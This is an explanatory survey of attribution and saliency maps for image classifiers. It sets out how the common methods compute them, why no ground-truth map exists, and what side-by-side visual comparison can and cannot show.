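# Judging saliency and attribution maps by eye: side-by-side comparison without ground truth

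## What an attribution map is and how the common methods compute one

An attribution map is an array of numbers that gives each element of a model's input a value for its contribution to the model's output. For a photograph, the elements are pixels, and people usually view the map as a coloured picture in which the strongest colours mark the pixels that contributed most to a prediction. Researchers use these maps to look for the causes of a model's errors. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An attribution map might reveal this kind of fault, which a good accuracy score can hide.

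The many methods for computing attribution maps often produce different maps for the same prediction. Nobody knows the correct map for a trained network, so researchers who propose a new method have often compared its maps with those of older methods by eye, side by side.

Attribution maps are also called "saliency maps", and *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) lists "sensitivity map" and "pixel attribution map" as further names. The word "saliency" is also used for models that predict where people will look in a picture. That is a different task, and its predictions can be checked against eye-tracking recordings.

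### Image classifiers, logits and probabilities

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for every class on a fixed list. An early example, studied in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), took a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and returned scores for 1,000 classes.

Between input and output lie the layers of a convolutional neural network (CNN). A convolutional layer slides small learned filters across the image and produces feature maps, which are grids holding the strength of each filter's response at each position. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. After many such steps the last layer produces one number per class, the logit. Logits can take any value, and the softmax function turns them into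 probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

An attribution method needs a single output to explain, and it matters whether that output is a logit or a probability. If an image patch raises every logit by 1, the probabilities don't change, as *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) points out. The paper still recommends using logits, because contributions to a probability shrink when the model is very confident. It subtracts the average weight across classes so that a feature that helps all classes equally scores zero. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred logits for a different reason when they generated images typical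 of a class. A class's probability can rise just because the scores of the other classes fall.

### The map and its rendering

An attribution method outputs a list of numbers, and rendering turns them into a picture that a person can look at. For a colour photograph, the first step is usually to choose how to reduce each pixel's three values (red, green and blue) to one. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three magnitudes, while Shrikumar and colleagues added the three scores together. A pixel with the values 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1 gets 0.5 under the first rule and 0.1 under the second.

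Drawing the map also involves choosing how to treat negative and extreme values and which colour scale to use. Smilkov and colleagues found the mapping from values to colours "surprisingly nuanced" and warned that it can strongly affect the viewer's impression. Two pictures of the same array may therefore look different.

### The gradient, and the gradient times the input

The plain gradient is the simplest map. For pixel $i$ of an image $x$ it is the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel:

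$$M_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The derivative of the logit with respect to a pixel measures how fast the logit rises or falls as that pixel's value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan and colleagues applied this method to deep image classifiers in 2013, and a similar technique had been used earlier in Bayesian classification. Their argument starts from a linear model, a weighted sum of the pixels, in which the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the derivatives are the weights of that function. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass.

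Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel itself:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar and colleagues describe the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. A positive product at a pixel means that setting that pixel to zero would lower the score, to the extent that the local slope predicts the change. The multiplication also changes how the map looks, because the map now includes the image's pixel values.

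Gradient and gradient times input can rank inputs differently even in a model with only two inputs. Let $y = 3a - 2b$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, so that $y = 3 - 4 = -1$. The gradient is (3, −2) for any values of $a$ and $b$. Gradient times input is (3, −4). If we measure importance by absolute value, the gradient ranks $a$ first and gradient times input ranks $b$ first.

Both calculations are correct. The gradient describes the effect of small changes. Raising $a$ by 0.1 adds 0.3 to $y$, and raising $b$ by 0.1 subtracts only 0.2. Gradient times input explains why $y$ is −1 instead of 0, with $a$ adding 3 and $b$ subtracting 4. Simonyan and colleagues define importance in a linear model by the magnitude of the weight, whereas Smilkov and colleagues think it makes sense to treat weight times value as an input's contribution to the score. The disagreement doesn't come from the depth or opacity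 of neural networks, because this model is simple enough to read at a glance.

### Integrated Gradients

A gradient describes a function only very close to a given input, where the function can be flat. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, even though moving from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ raised the output from 0 to 1.

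Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a second input for comparison. This baseline, $x'$, stands for the absence of the features; they propose a black image for object recognition and an all-zero embedding vector for text. The attribution to pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 g_i(\alpha) \, d\alpha$$

where $g_i(\alpha)$ is the derivative of the model's output $F$ with respect to pixel $i$, taken at the point $x' + \alpha (x - x')$. Sundararajan and colleagues take $F$ to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability does. The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image, along a straight line between them. The formula averages the pixel's gradient along that line and multiplies the average by the distance the pixel has travelled. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The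 average is 0.5, the distance is 2, and the attribution is 1, which is the whole change in the output.

That agreement holds in general. Completeness is the property that the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

At each point on the line, the chain rule splits the output's rate of change into one term per pixel. Integrating each term along the line gives that pixel's attribution, and by the fundamental theorem of calculus, the attributions sum to the total change in output. If a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 for a photograph and 0.01 for a black image, the attributions sum to 0.89. Software replaces the integral with a sum over typically 20 to 300 points, so the computed attributions add up to the change in output only approximately.

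For the linear model, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives (3, −4), the same as gradient times input. With a baseline of (1, 0) it gives (0, −4), so two maps can also disagree because they use different baselines.

### SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation

Plain gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad, from 2017, adds random noise to the image several times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

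$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $n$ is the number of copies, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that much of the speckle comes from derivatives that change sharply between images that look identical to people, and they plotted such changes for one pixel along a very short line in the space of images. If so, an average over nearby images would be more informative than the value at one image. They chose both settings by inspecting the pictures, settling on noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values and seeing little change beyond 50 copies. The same averaging works with Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation in place of the plain gradient.

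*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), defines SmoothGrad as an average of the derivatives' absolute values, while the 2017 formula averages the signed derivatives. If a pixel's derivative is +1 for half the noisy copies of the input and −1 for the other half, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 1. Anyone comparing two SmoothGrad maps needs to know which formula produced each.

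Guided Backpropagation is older and changes the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced it to visualise what activates the units of a network without pooling layers (the layers that usually shrink feature maps). During ordinary backpropagation a ReLU passes the gradient signal back if its own input was positive in the forward pass, and blocks the signal otherwise. Guided Backpropagation adds a condition, that the returning signal must be positive too:

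$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[z^{l} > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0] \cdot R^{l+1}$$

Here $z^l$ is the ReLU's input, $R^{l+1}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above, $R^l$ is the signal passed to the layer below, and each bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a signal of −0.5 reaches a ReLU that was active, ordinary backpropagation passes on −0.5 and Guided Backpropagation passes on 0. This is meant to remove units that lower the chosen output and keep those that raise it. Springenberg and colleagues state that the result is no longer a true gradient. Wang and colleagues point out that it also cannot show which parts of an image counted against a class.

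### Grad-CAM and occlusion

Grad-CAM works at the level of regions. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the last convolutional layer, on the reasoning that its feature maps respond to things like object parts and still preserve the layout of the image, which later fully connected layers discard. The method first gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight, the average over its $Z$ positions of the gradient of the class logit:

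$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big)$$

A region scores highly if filters that favour the class respond strongly there. Selvaraju and colleagues included the final ReLU to keep only evidence in favour of the class; without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects as well. The map is as coarse as the layer it comes from. In VGG and AlexNet, two widely used CNNs of the time, that means 14 by 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the photograph, and this interpolation produces the smooth blobs of a typical Grad-CAM picture. For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the stretched map by a Guided Backpropagation map and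 named the result Guided Grad-CAM.

Occlusion needs no gradients at all. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. As a formula, the attribution to a patch $p$ is the drop in the output $f$ when the square covers the patch:

$$\phi_p(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

In one example, covering a Pomeranian's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and when the face was hidden but the dog's ball was visible, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". In another, a single feature map in a late layer responded most strongly to lettering on a car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. Occlusion requires a separate run of the network for every position of the covering square. A 14 by 14 grid of positions takes 196 runs, while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and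 part of a backward pass. On the linear model, replacing one input at a time with zero gives (3, −4) again.

### Methods in use today

Sarpong and Commey recently judged which methods suit which models, based on literature up to the end of 2024. They did not count users. For CNNs that classify images, they name Grad-CAM and a variant, HiResCAM, as the standard choices for coarse maps. For pixel-level maps, they name Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients, which averages over many baselines drawn from the data. They also list layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which pass shares of the output backwards through the network under fixed rules, and methods that extend occlusion by covering the image with random masks. They include SmoothGrad mainly as a way to make pixel-level maps readable. They do not list the plain gradient or Guided Backpropagation.

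On tables of data, such as credit records, the usual tools are the SHAP methods, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Methods specific to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, trace attention weights or relevance through the layers, although Integrated Gradients remains an option for text classifiers. Sarpong and Commey consider attribution for large language models largely an open problem because the same prompt can lead to different outputs, gradients take a lot of computation at that scale, and it is unclear whether an explanation should score word fragments, phrases or whole documents.

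## Why there is no correct map to compare against

Researchers can check a classifier's predictions against human-assigned image labels, but they have no such labels for attribution maps. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) explain in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that a correct map would require full knowledge of how the network reaches its decision, and people compute attribution maps because they lack that knowledge.

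### Three meanings of "ground truth"

Writers on attribution use "ground truth" for at least three things: the features that cause the label in the world, the features the model's output depends on, and the region a person would mark as the object. For a photograph of a husky, these might be the dog's build and coat, the snow behind it, and an outline drawn around the dog.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the causes of the label from the causes of the prediction. They want an explanation to describe the causes of the prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. A map is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it matches what a person expects the model to use. Comparing a map with an outline of the object measures plausibility.

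Suppose the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow labels a husky on snow "wolf". One method's map highlights the dog and another's highlights the snow. The map that highlights the dog scores higher against an outline of the dog, but the map that highlights the snow is the faithful one. Now suppose a different classifier makes the same mistake because of the dog's face, and the two methods produce the same two maps. This time the map that highlights the dog is faithful. The photograph, the outline and both maps are identical in the two cases, so nobody can tell from them whether a map that highlights the background is wrong or correctly shows that the model relies on the background.

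Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem when they considered scoring maps by the share of attribution inside a hand-drawn box around the object. In one of their examples, Integrated Gradients highlighted the leaf under a cabbage butterfly, and the leaf may well have contributed to the prediction. They could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish faults in the model from faults in the attribution method, or either from side effects of altering the image.

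Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give an example in which the better-looking map is wrong. They altered MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by setting the brightness of each image's top left corner to 255 × y/9 for the digit y, so the corner was black for a 0 and white for a 9. A network trained on these images was more than 99 per cent accurate. One map, made by an edge detector followed by blurring, traced the digit without using the network at all. The other, made by Expected Gradients with training images as baselines, highlighted the corner. Removing the corner patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied on it heavily. A viewer who prefers the map that traces the digit may therefore be choosing a picture that contains no information about the network. They call the example contrived, and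 it doesn't show how often real networks behave like this.

The causes of the label and the causes of the prediction can also differ without any hidden trick. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a dataset with two highly correlated features and a model that uses only one of them. A map that is "true to the model" assigns the other feature no importance. Someone who wants a map "true to the data" would object, because both features carry much the same information about the label.

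If the same model is trained again from a different starting point, it may rely on the other feature instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if equally good models rank two correlated features in opposite orders, no single ranking can be right about every model. This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about the world from a model's attributions, but less of a problem for someone who wants to explain one fixed model, because that model does use one feature and not the other.

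### Importance in a function that is fully known

It is tempting to think that the difficulty would disappear if people could see inside the network. A function of two inputs shows that it would not:

$$f(a, b) = \min(1,\; a + b)$$

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs. Let $a$ be 1 if the first dog is visible and 0 if it is hidden, define $b$ the same way for the second dog, and let $f$ be the score for "dog". Either dog alone raises the score to its maximum of 1. Both are visible, so the input is (1, 1) and the score is 1.

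The gradient at (1, 1) is (0, 0), because $a + b$ is 2 and the function is flat there. Hiding one dog at a time (occlusion) also gives (0, 0), because $f(0, 1)$ and $f(1, 0)$ still equal 1.

Integrated Gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) follows the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The slope for each input is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. Each input moves a distance of 1 with an average slope of 0.5, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5).

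A feature's Shapley value, which the SHAP methods estimate, is its average contribution to the score when features are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders. Whichever of $a$ and $b$ comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so the attribution is again (0.5, 0.5).

However, Integrated Gradients gives (0, 0) from a baseline of (1, 0), because the score is already 1 at that baseline and there is no change to divide.

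| Calculation | Attribution to $a$ | Attribution to $b$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Does a small change in one input change the score? |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 0 | 0 | Does the score fall if one dog is hidden and the other stays? |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | How does the rise from no dogs to two divide if both appear gradually together? |
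| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much does each dog add, averaged over the order of arrival? |
| Integrated Gradients from (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | How does the change in score divide if the first dog was there all along? |

These numbers are all valid, but each is easy to misread. A viewer who sees zeros might conclude that the dogs don't affect the prediction, yet hiding both of them takes the score to 0. A viewer who sees 0.5 for each dog might expect the score to halve when one is hidden, but it stays at 1. No pair of numbers for $a$ and $b$ can directly express that either dog alone is enough, because that fact is about the two inputs jointly and an attribution map has one number per input.

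Two methods can also disagree even when they share a baseline and both satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change to it, giving (1, 0). Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5), because whichever input is changed from its baseline value second raises the minimum from 0 to 1. They write that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

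### Choosing a baseline

A photograph has no obvious baseline image. Sturmfels and colleagues examined the choice using Inception V4, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With the usual black baseline, Integrated Gradients gave the black parts of a killer whale zero attribution because those pixels don't differ from the baseline. A baseline of any other single colour has the same effect on pixels of that colour.

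Integrated Gradients gives zero attribution to a pixel that equals the baseline, because it defines such a pixel as absent. This becomes a problem when the model uses the baseline value as information. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives it an attribution of 0, although that level would be fatal.

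They went through several alternatives, each with its own drawback:

- The image that differs most from the original, within the allowed range of pixel values, has no pixels in common with it. But it contains a great deal of information about the original, so it hardly represents missing information.
- A blurred copy looks like missing information to a person. But blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so smooth areas tend to get low attributions.
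- Random noise favours no colour. But some noise pixels will happen to match the image, so one has to average over many draws.
- Real training images, as in Expected Gradients, represent a missing pixel by the values it usually takes. The average needs more samples to settle than a single baseline does.

Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline. The two-dog function shows why any one baseline is unlikely to be best in general. The baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) give different comparisons, and which is useful depends on what the viewer wants to know.

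### Shifting the input without changing the prediction

Kindermans and colleagues asked whether maps stay the same when the data are merely written down differently. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. The second network was a copy of the first in which only the biases of the first layer had changed. A bias is the constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. If the shift is $m$ and a unit has weights $w$ and bias $b_1$, the new bias is

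$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{T} m$$

and the two terms cancel the shift exactly. The networks had identical weights, gave identical outputs for every pair of corresponding images and were both 98.3 per cent accurate.

A unit with one input, a weight of 2 and a bias of 0 has a sum of 1 when the pixel value is 0.5. Shifting the pixel to −0.5 and raising the bias to 2 leaves the sum at 1. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient times input changes from 1 to −1.

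In the full experiment, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, while gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation gave different ones. Integrated Gradients gave different maps with an all-zero baseline but identical maps when the baseline was the darkest value in the data. SmoothGrad's maps differed whenever those of the underlying method did.

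Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also failed when the shift was not constant. Kindermans and colleagues added a faint checkerboard to every image and adjusted the biases to cancel it, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. They then used a shift computed from a hand-drawn cat, limited to 0.3 in either direction so that handwritten digits remained visible, and the maps for a digit showed a cat. Of the methods they tried with the cat shift, only PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from the covariance of the data, was unaffected.

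How serious this is depends on how one interprets the baseline. Zero is black in the first network's data and white in the second's, so Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline compares the digit with a black image for the first network and a white image for the second. There is no reason to expect the same map from both. If the baseline is shifted along with the data, the differences between image and baseline stay the same, as do the gradients along the line between them, so the two maps agree exactly, even in the cat example.

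The experiment shows that the result of Integrated Gradients can depend on a convention about pixel values that has no effect on the prediction and that the viewer may not know about. It does not show that the method miscalculates. The dependence matters in practice because many gradient implementations use the all-zero baseline, as Sarpong and Commey note. Kindermans and colleagues say that normalising the data would have protected many of the methods against these particular shifts, but they do not regard this as a general solution.

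### Tasks where logic fixes the relevant inputs

One way to get closer to a correct map is to train networks on tasks so simple that the rules determine which inputs matter. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, did this with 21 small datasets built from AND, OR and XOR gates. They define XOR as true when exactly one input is true. Each dataset also contained inputs that did not affect the label. All inputs to an AND gate matter when it is true, but a single false input is enough to make it false.

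The 336 experiments tested 14 attribution methods on small convolutional networks and transformers. They involved 404,880 trained networks, most of them retrained copies used to check the maps. The main results come only from the original models that classified every case correctly, about three quarters of them.

Their basic requirement was only that an input needed to settle the answer should score higher than every irrelevant input. The table gives two failure rates for some of the methods, in per cent, averaged with equal weight for both classes. "Cases with a failure" is the share of cases in which at least one needed input scored below the highest irrelevant one. "Relevant inputs missed" is the share of all inputs carrying relevant information that scored below the highest irrelevant one.

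| Method | Cases with a failure | Relevant inputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 26.4 | 21.5 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 27.6 | 22.1 |
| DeepLIFT | 32.2 | 26.1 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.2 | 35.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 46.5 | 38.9 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.4 | 42.3 |

These rates are, if anything, generous to the methods, because negative scores can be read in different ways and Schwenke and Atzmueller chose the reading that gave each method the fewest failures. They also found that the ranking of the methods depended on the task. KernelSHAP ranked near the top on datasets that mixed AND and OR gates, but near the bottom on datasets that also included XOR gates.

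The rules of the task determine which inputs affect the label, but not which inputs the network uses. Schwenke and Atzmueller infer from perfect accuracy that the network depends on the same inputs, and they acknowledge that this is only an approximation. A network might output 0.97 or 0.93 depending on an input that is irrelevant to the label and be right both times, and a map that gives that input some credit would be faithful. It would therefore be wrong to say that Integrated Gradients is mistaken about a quarter of the time.

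The two-dog function is an OR gate when its inputs are 0 or 1, and OR gates are another source of apparent failures. When both inputs are 1, removing either one changes nothing, so a method that removes one input at a time correctly gives both a score of zero. An irrelevant input with even a tiny effect then ranks above both. The test counts this as a failure of the method, although each score correctly measures the effect of removing one input. The failure rates therefore combine errors in the maps, imperfections in the networks, and disagreements about what a score should mean.

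### An impossibility theorem

The examples so far leave open whether a better method might avoid these problems. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that a large family of methods cannot. Their theorem has two assumptions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.
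- The class of models under consideration is moderately rich, which roughly means that it includes functions that can bend freely between the baseline and the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, the attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves, such as whether a small increase in a feature raises or lowers the output.

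A single feature with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose one model is $f(x) = x$, and another, $g$, rises as $3x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and then falls as $2 - x$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both. Yet a small increase in $x$ from 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$. Anyone who guesses the direction from the attribution must make the same guess for both models, and so will be wrong about one of them. Linearity extends the argument to models that add up one such function per feature.

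The theorem is about what can happen across a class of models. It doesn't imply that Integrated Gradients misleads on every network, and it gives no estimate of how many trained networks resemble $g$. Bilodeau and colleagues also report experiments in which the problem arises for neural networks on real data.

The theorem shows that satisfying completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients does, is not enough for an attribution method to reveal the model's behaviour. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

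The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. In the example, the gradient correctly gives 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$ because the question was about small changes. Running the model again at $x = 1.01$ also answers the question without any attribution, since $f$ gives 1.01 and $g$ gives 0.99. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that simple repeated evaluation of this kind can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients once the question is specific.

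### Can axioms or a precise question settle it?

Sundararajan and colleagues hoped to replace the missing correct map with axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have. One axiom, sensitivity, requires a feature to get a non-zero attribution if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. Another, implementation invariance, requires two networks to get the same attributions if they give the same output for every input, even if they are built differently inside. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation violate sensitivity, while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation violate implementation invariance.

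If we also require completeness, linearity and zero credit for features the function ignores, only "path methods" remain. These add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. If we further require equal credit for interchangeable features with equal values, the only path left is the straight line, which gives Integrated Gradients.

These requirements do narrow the options, but they don't determine a single correct map. The choice of baseline is still open. If a method may average over several routes, Shapley values also satisfy the requirements, which is how the two answers for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ arise.

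Sarpong and Commey accept this and defend axioms on other grounds. They argue that the question of which of two conflicting maps is correct is usually a question of which axioms one prefers. They recommend that researchers report the choices behind a map, such as the baseline, the path and what it means for a feature to be absent. Such a report can explain why two maps differ, but a viewer can't use it to determine whether snow caused the classifier to output "wolf". Integrated Gradients satisfies all of the axioms above and still gives $f$ and $g$ the same attribution.

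A map is easier to check against a precise question. *Towards Rigorous Interpretations* (Afchar, Guigue and Hennequin, 2021) observes that what counts as "relevant" depends on the task and that published definitions are not always consistent. Bilodeau and colleagues give two examples of questions specific enough to answer: how income affects the predicted probability that a borrower defaults, and whether an image classifier's predictions rely on a watermark. For the husky, one could replace the snow with grass in many photographs, count how often the label changes, and compare the result with a map that highlights the snow.

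The answer still depends on what replaces the snow. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that replacing part of a natural image may introduce artefacts or produce an image unlike anything the model saw in training, so they use synthetic data. Someone also has to think of testing the snow in the first place. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, far too many to test in every combination, so an attribution map can still be useful for suggesting which regions to test.

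## How side-by-side comparison works and what it can show

A side-by-side comparison is a grid of pictures. Each row is usually for one photograph, and each column holds the maps from one attribution method. Readers judge which column looks best.

### The SmoothGrad comparison

The 2017 paper on SmoothGrad sets out the procedure clearly. Smilkov and colleagues wrote that they could not evaluate maps quantitatively without ground truth. They therefore followed five earlier papers, including those on Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, and judged the maps by eye against two criteria:

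- Visual coherence: the highlights fall on the object and not on the background.
- Class discriminativity: maps for two classes in one image highlight different objects. In a photograph of a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should concentrate on the monkey and the map for "spoon" on the spoon.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" compared the visual coherence of maps from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. The researchers inspected a random sample of 200 images and concluded that SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than the plain gradient's and Integrated Gradients'. Guided Backpropagation produced the sharpest maps but was prone to fail, especially on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most.

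SmoothGrad made a large difference in three of the printed figure's six rows. In the other three it made little difference, and Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps. Including these weak cases makes the figure more informative than one that shows only successes. Smilkov and colleagues also put the maps for more than 200 images online, so anyone who doubted the choice of rows could look at the rest.

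They did not report a count, however, so "consistently" could mean 160 or 199 images out of 200. They also judged their own method, and they don't describe hiding the methods' names during the judging.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" compares how well different methods discriminate between classes, using images with at least two objects that the network might recognise. The comparison computes a map for each of two classes, rescales both maps to run from 0 to 1, and subtracts one from the other. The result is coloured red where the first class dominates and blue where the second does. The rescaling can distort the difference if the model responds much more strongly for one class than for the other. SmoothGrad appears to separate the objects best and Guided Backpropagation worst, but the paper leaves open why.

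### The same figure in research on eye movements

Researchers who predict where people look in a picture also publish grids of this kind. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) report that most papers in their field show maps from several models for the same images, often to highlight improvements over earlier models. These papers may use a few anecdotal images to represent a model's strengths and weaknesses.

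Side-by-side comparison is problematic because contrast strongly affects how people perceive a map, as earlier work found. Viewers judge mainly by the brightest spots, while small values are hard to see and have little influence. Two maps that differ mainly in their faint regions may therefore look equally good.

These researchers can check their impressions against records of where people looked. The MIT300 benchmark contains 300 photographs, with eye-tracking data from 39 people who looked freely at each one for two seconds. A figure can include a column showing where they looked, so that readers can compare each model's map with it. Numerical scores are also available, but the eight that Bylinskii and colleagues analysed rank models differently. For example, some penalize a model more for places it missed, and others for places it highlighted wrongly. Bylinskii and colleagues recommend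 printing pictures next to the maps that show which regions raised or lowered a score.

A figure of attribution maps has no column showing the correct map, so readers have to judge the maps against their own idea of which parts of the input the model should use.

### How papers from 2026 use the figure

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) shows its masks, which are produced before the classification step, side by side with maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. The paper reports that the masks mostly cover the regions that the other methods highlight. It suggests that the masks cover more in some places because the other maps explain one particular class and the masks do not. On medical images, it finds the masks sharper in structure but often less localised.

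Here the older methods are used in place of the missing ground truth. Their agreement is weak evidence because the four methods are not independent. Three of them use gradients, and Guided Grad-CAM includes Grad-CAM. The suggested reason for the extra regions may be right, but the pictures are equally consistent with the masks including irrelevant parts of the image.

Other papers rely less on the figure. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) introduce Reveal-IG, a relative of Integrated Gradients. It replaces the line of single images with a series of noisy versions of the photograph whose noise gradually shrinks, and it averages the model's response at each stage. The paper shows maps from eight methods for randomly selected images, alongside scores on 1,000 images. Murphy and Shrestha claim that Reveal-IG separates evidence for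 a class (red) from evidence against it (blue) more clearly than the other methods. They add that the methods look more alike once the signs are dropped, so a reader who saw only the unsigned maps might not notice the advantage.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) puts its comparison in an appendix. The figure covers six images and applies the same colour rules to every method. A casual reader could easily miss that every map explains the image's label rather than the model's prediction. The model predicted "English setter" for one dog, a kuvasz, so the maps in that row explain a class it did not choose. The main results are numerical, and the paper warns that agreement with a human-drawn outline is not the same as faithfulness.

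### The argument behind the figure

When authors or readers prefer the map that falls more neatly on the object, they rely on an argument that usually goes unstated:

1. The model recognises an object by the object's own pixels.
2. A good map shows which pixels the model uses.
3. Map A lies more on the object than map B.
4. Therefore A is the better map.

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that models recognise objects by the objects' own pixels. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) tested this claim in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They outlined the object in each of 100 correctly classified images, ten per class. They then blocked the network's internal responses bit by bit in random order, either on the object or on the background. After each step, they measured the margin between the correct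 class's logit and the highest other logit. Blocking responses on the object reduced this margin more than blocking those on the background.

This average comes from one network, and it shows that the object matters more than the background, though the background may still matter. The test also left out misclassified images, which are often the ones people want a map for. A network that gets an image wrong may well have relied on something other than the object. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that networks are known to use context. The classifier that relied on snow is an extreme case.

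Saying that a good map shows which pixels the model uses is close to defining faithfulness, but "uses" is ambiguous. For the two dogs in the earlier example, the gradient map would be blank and the Integrated Gradients map brightly coloured. A viewer may prefer the coloured map, although the two maps measure different things.

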